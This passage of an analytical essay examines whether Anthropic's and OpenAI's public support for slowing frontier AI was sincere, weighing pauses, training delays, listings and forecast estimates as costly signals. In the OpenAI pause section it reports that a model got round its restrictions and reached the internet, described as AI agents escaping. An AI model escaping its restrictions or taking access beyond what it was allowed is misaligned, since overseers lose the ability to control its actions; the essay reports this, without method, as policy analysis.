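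A lab can sincerely support a slowdown and also have a commercial motive for it. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, and that his proposals would also be good for his business in the long term. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. If so, a slowdown that all the labs joined would save each of them money without any of them losing its position in the race.

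Anthropic's plan to sell shares makes the charge harder to judge. It filed a draft with the regulator in early June, before the July incident, The Decoder reported. By September it hoped to list within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It arguably had a short-term interest in saying nothing alarming until it had raised the money, yet Amodei said publicly that AI companies had to slow down, and markets fell the following Monday. But Anthropic was also presenting itself to investors as the responsible lab, and silence after Coxon's resignation could have damaged that reputation.

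Altman presented his decision to postpone OpenAI's listing as a sacrifice for safety. Safety may have been one reason for the delay, but OpenAI had others. Nolan had reported on 9 September, two days before Altman's interview, that the company's timetable was already slipping towards the following year. OpenAI's losses were also growing, with an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

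The capture theory explains Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements better than Musk's, because his company was not leading the race and had less to gain from keeping the labs in their current order. It also doesn't fit well with Amodei's opposition to a federal law that would override state laws, since large companies usually prefer one mild set of rules. Still, Sacks proposed a fair test, which was whether the labs would slow down on their own.

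### What the labs did next

A costly signal is an action that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not make the sacrifice it requires. Endorsing an essay on social media requires almost no sacrifice, so later conduct is much better evidence of sincerity.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause began eight days after Altman's statement, but a new incident prompted it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that a model had got round its restrictions and gained access to the internet, which showed that the improvements OpenAI had made since July were not enough. Eleven days without its most important training runs must have been expensive. But a company that cared only about avoiding another public disaster would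 probably have paused too, so the episode shows that OpenAI takes escapes seriously but is weak evidence about whether it wants to develop AI more slowly.

Anthropic waited longer to act. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the main first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He stressed that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become.

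*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model for superintelligence. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because they share most of their assumptions.

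| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
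| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. The training delay achieves little in his model because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait does more because it applies to every new frontier model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had said would make a real difference.

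Häggström (2026) was more scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

These estimates measure how much the delay improves safety, not how much Anthropic gave up. A company could in principle sacrifice a lot for a useless precaution, but here the two are probably related, because Anthropic lost little progress if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later. Investors did not seem to see the delay as a sacrifice either. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares, which had gone on sale at $83 earlier that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although a share price can move for many reasons in one morning. Anthropic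 also announced the delay only after the listing, when it already had the investors' money.

| Action | What it cost | Costly signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements | Nothing | No |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and a longer hold on the largest run | Yes, a moderate one, though an incident came first |
| Altman's postponed listing | Uncertain, since the timetable was already slipping | Weak |
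| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders may publish embarrassing findings | Yes, if the evaluators are independent |
| OpenAI's September pause | Eleven days without its most capable models in training | Costly, but weak evidence of a wish to slow down |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on one run, while other research continued | Yes, a small one |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without its best model for some research, each time | Small so far |

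By Sacks's test, the labs did a little better than he had predicted. Both slowed some work before any law required it, and Anthropic did so without an incident forcing it to. But neither accepted a delay long enough to risk losing its position, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one he has imposed on Anthropic. A sceptic could call that hypocrisy, but it is also what one would expect if he believes that a long wait is safe for a company only when its competitors have to wait too.

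The 14-day wait may become a more revealing test as AI takes over more of the research, because two weeks without the best model will then slow Anthropic's progress more than they do now. The company adopted the wait as an experiment, so it can end it when the delay becomes a bigger setback.
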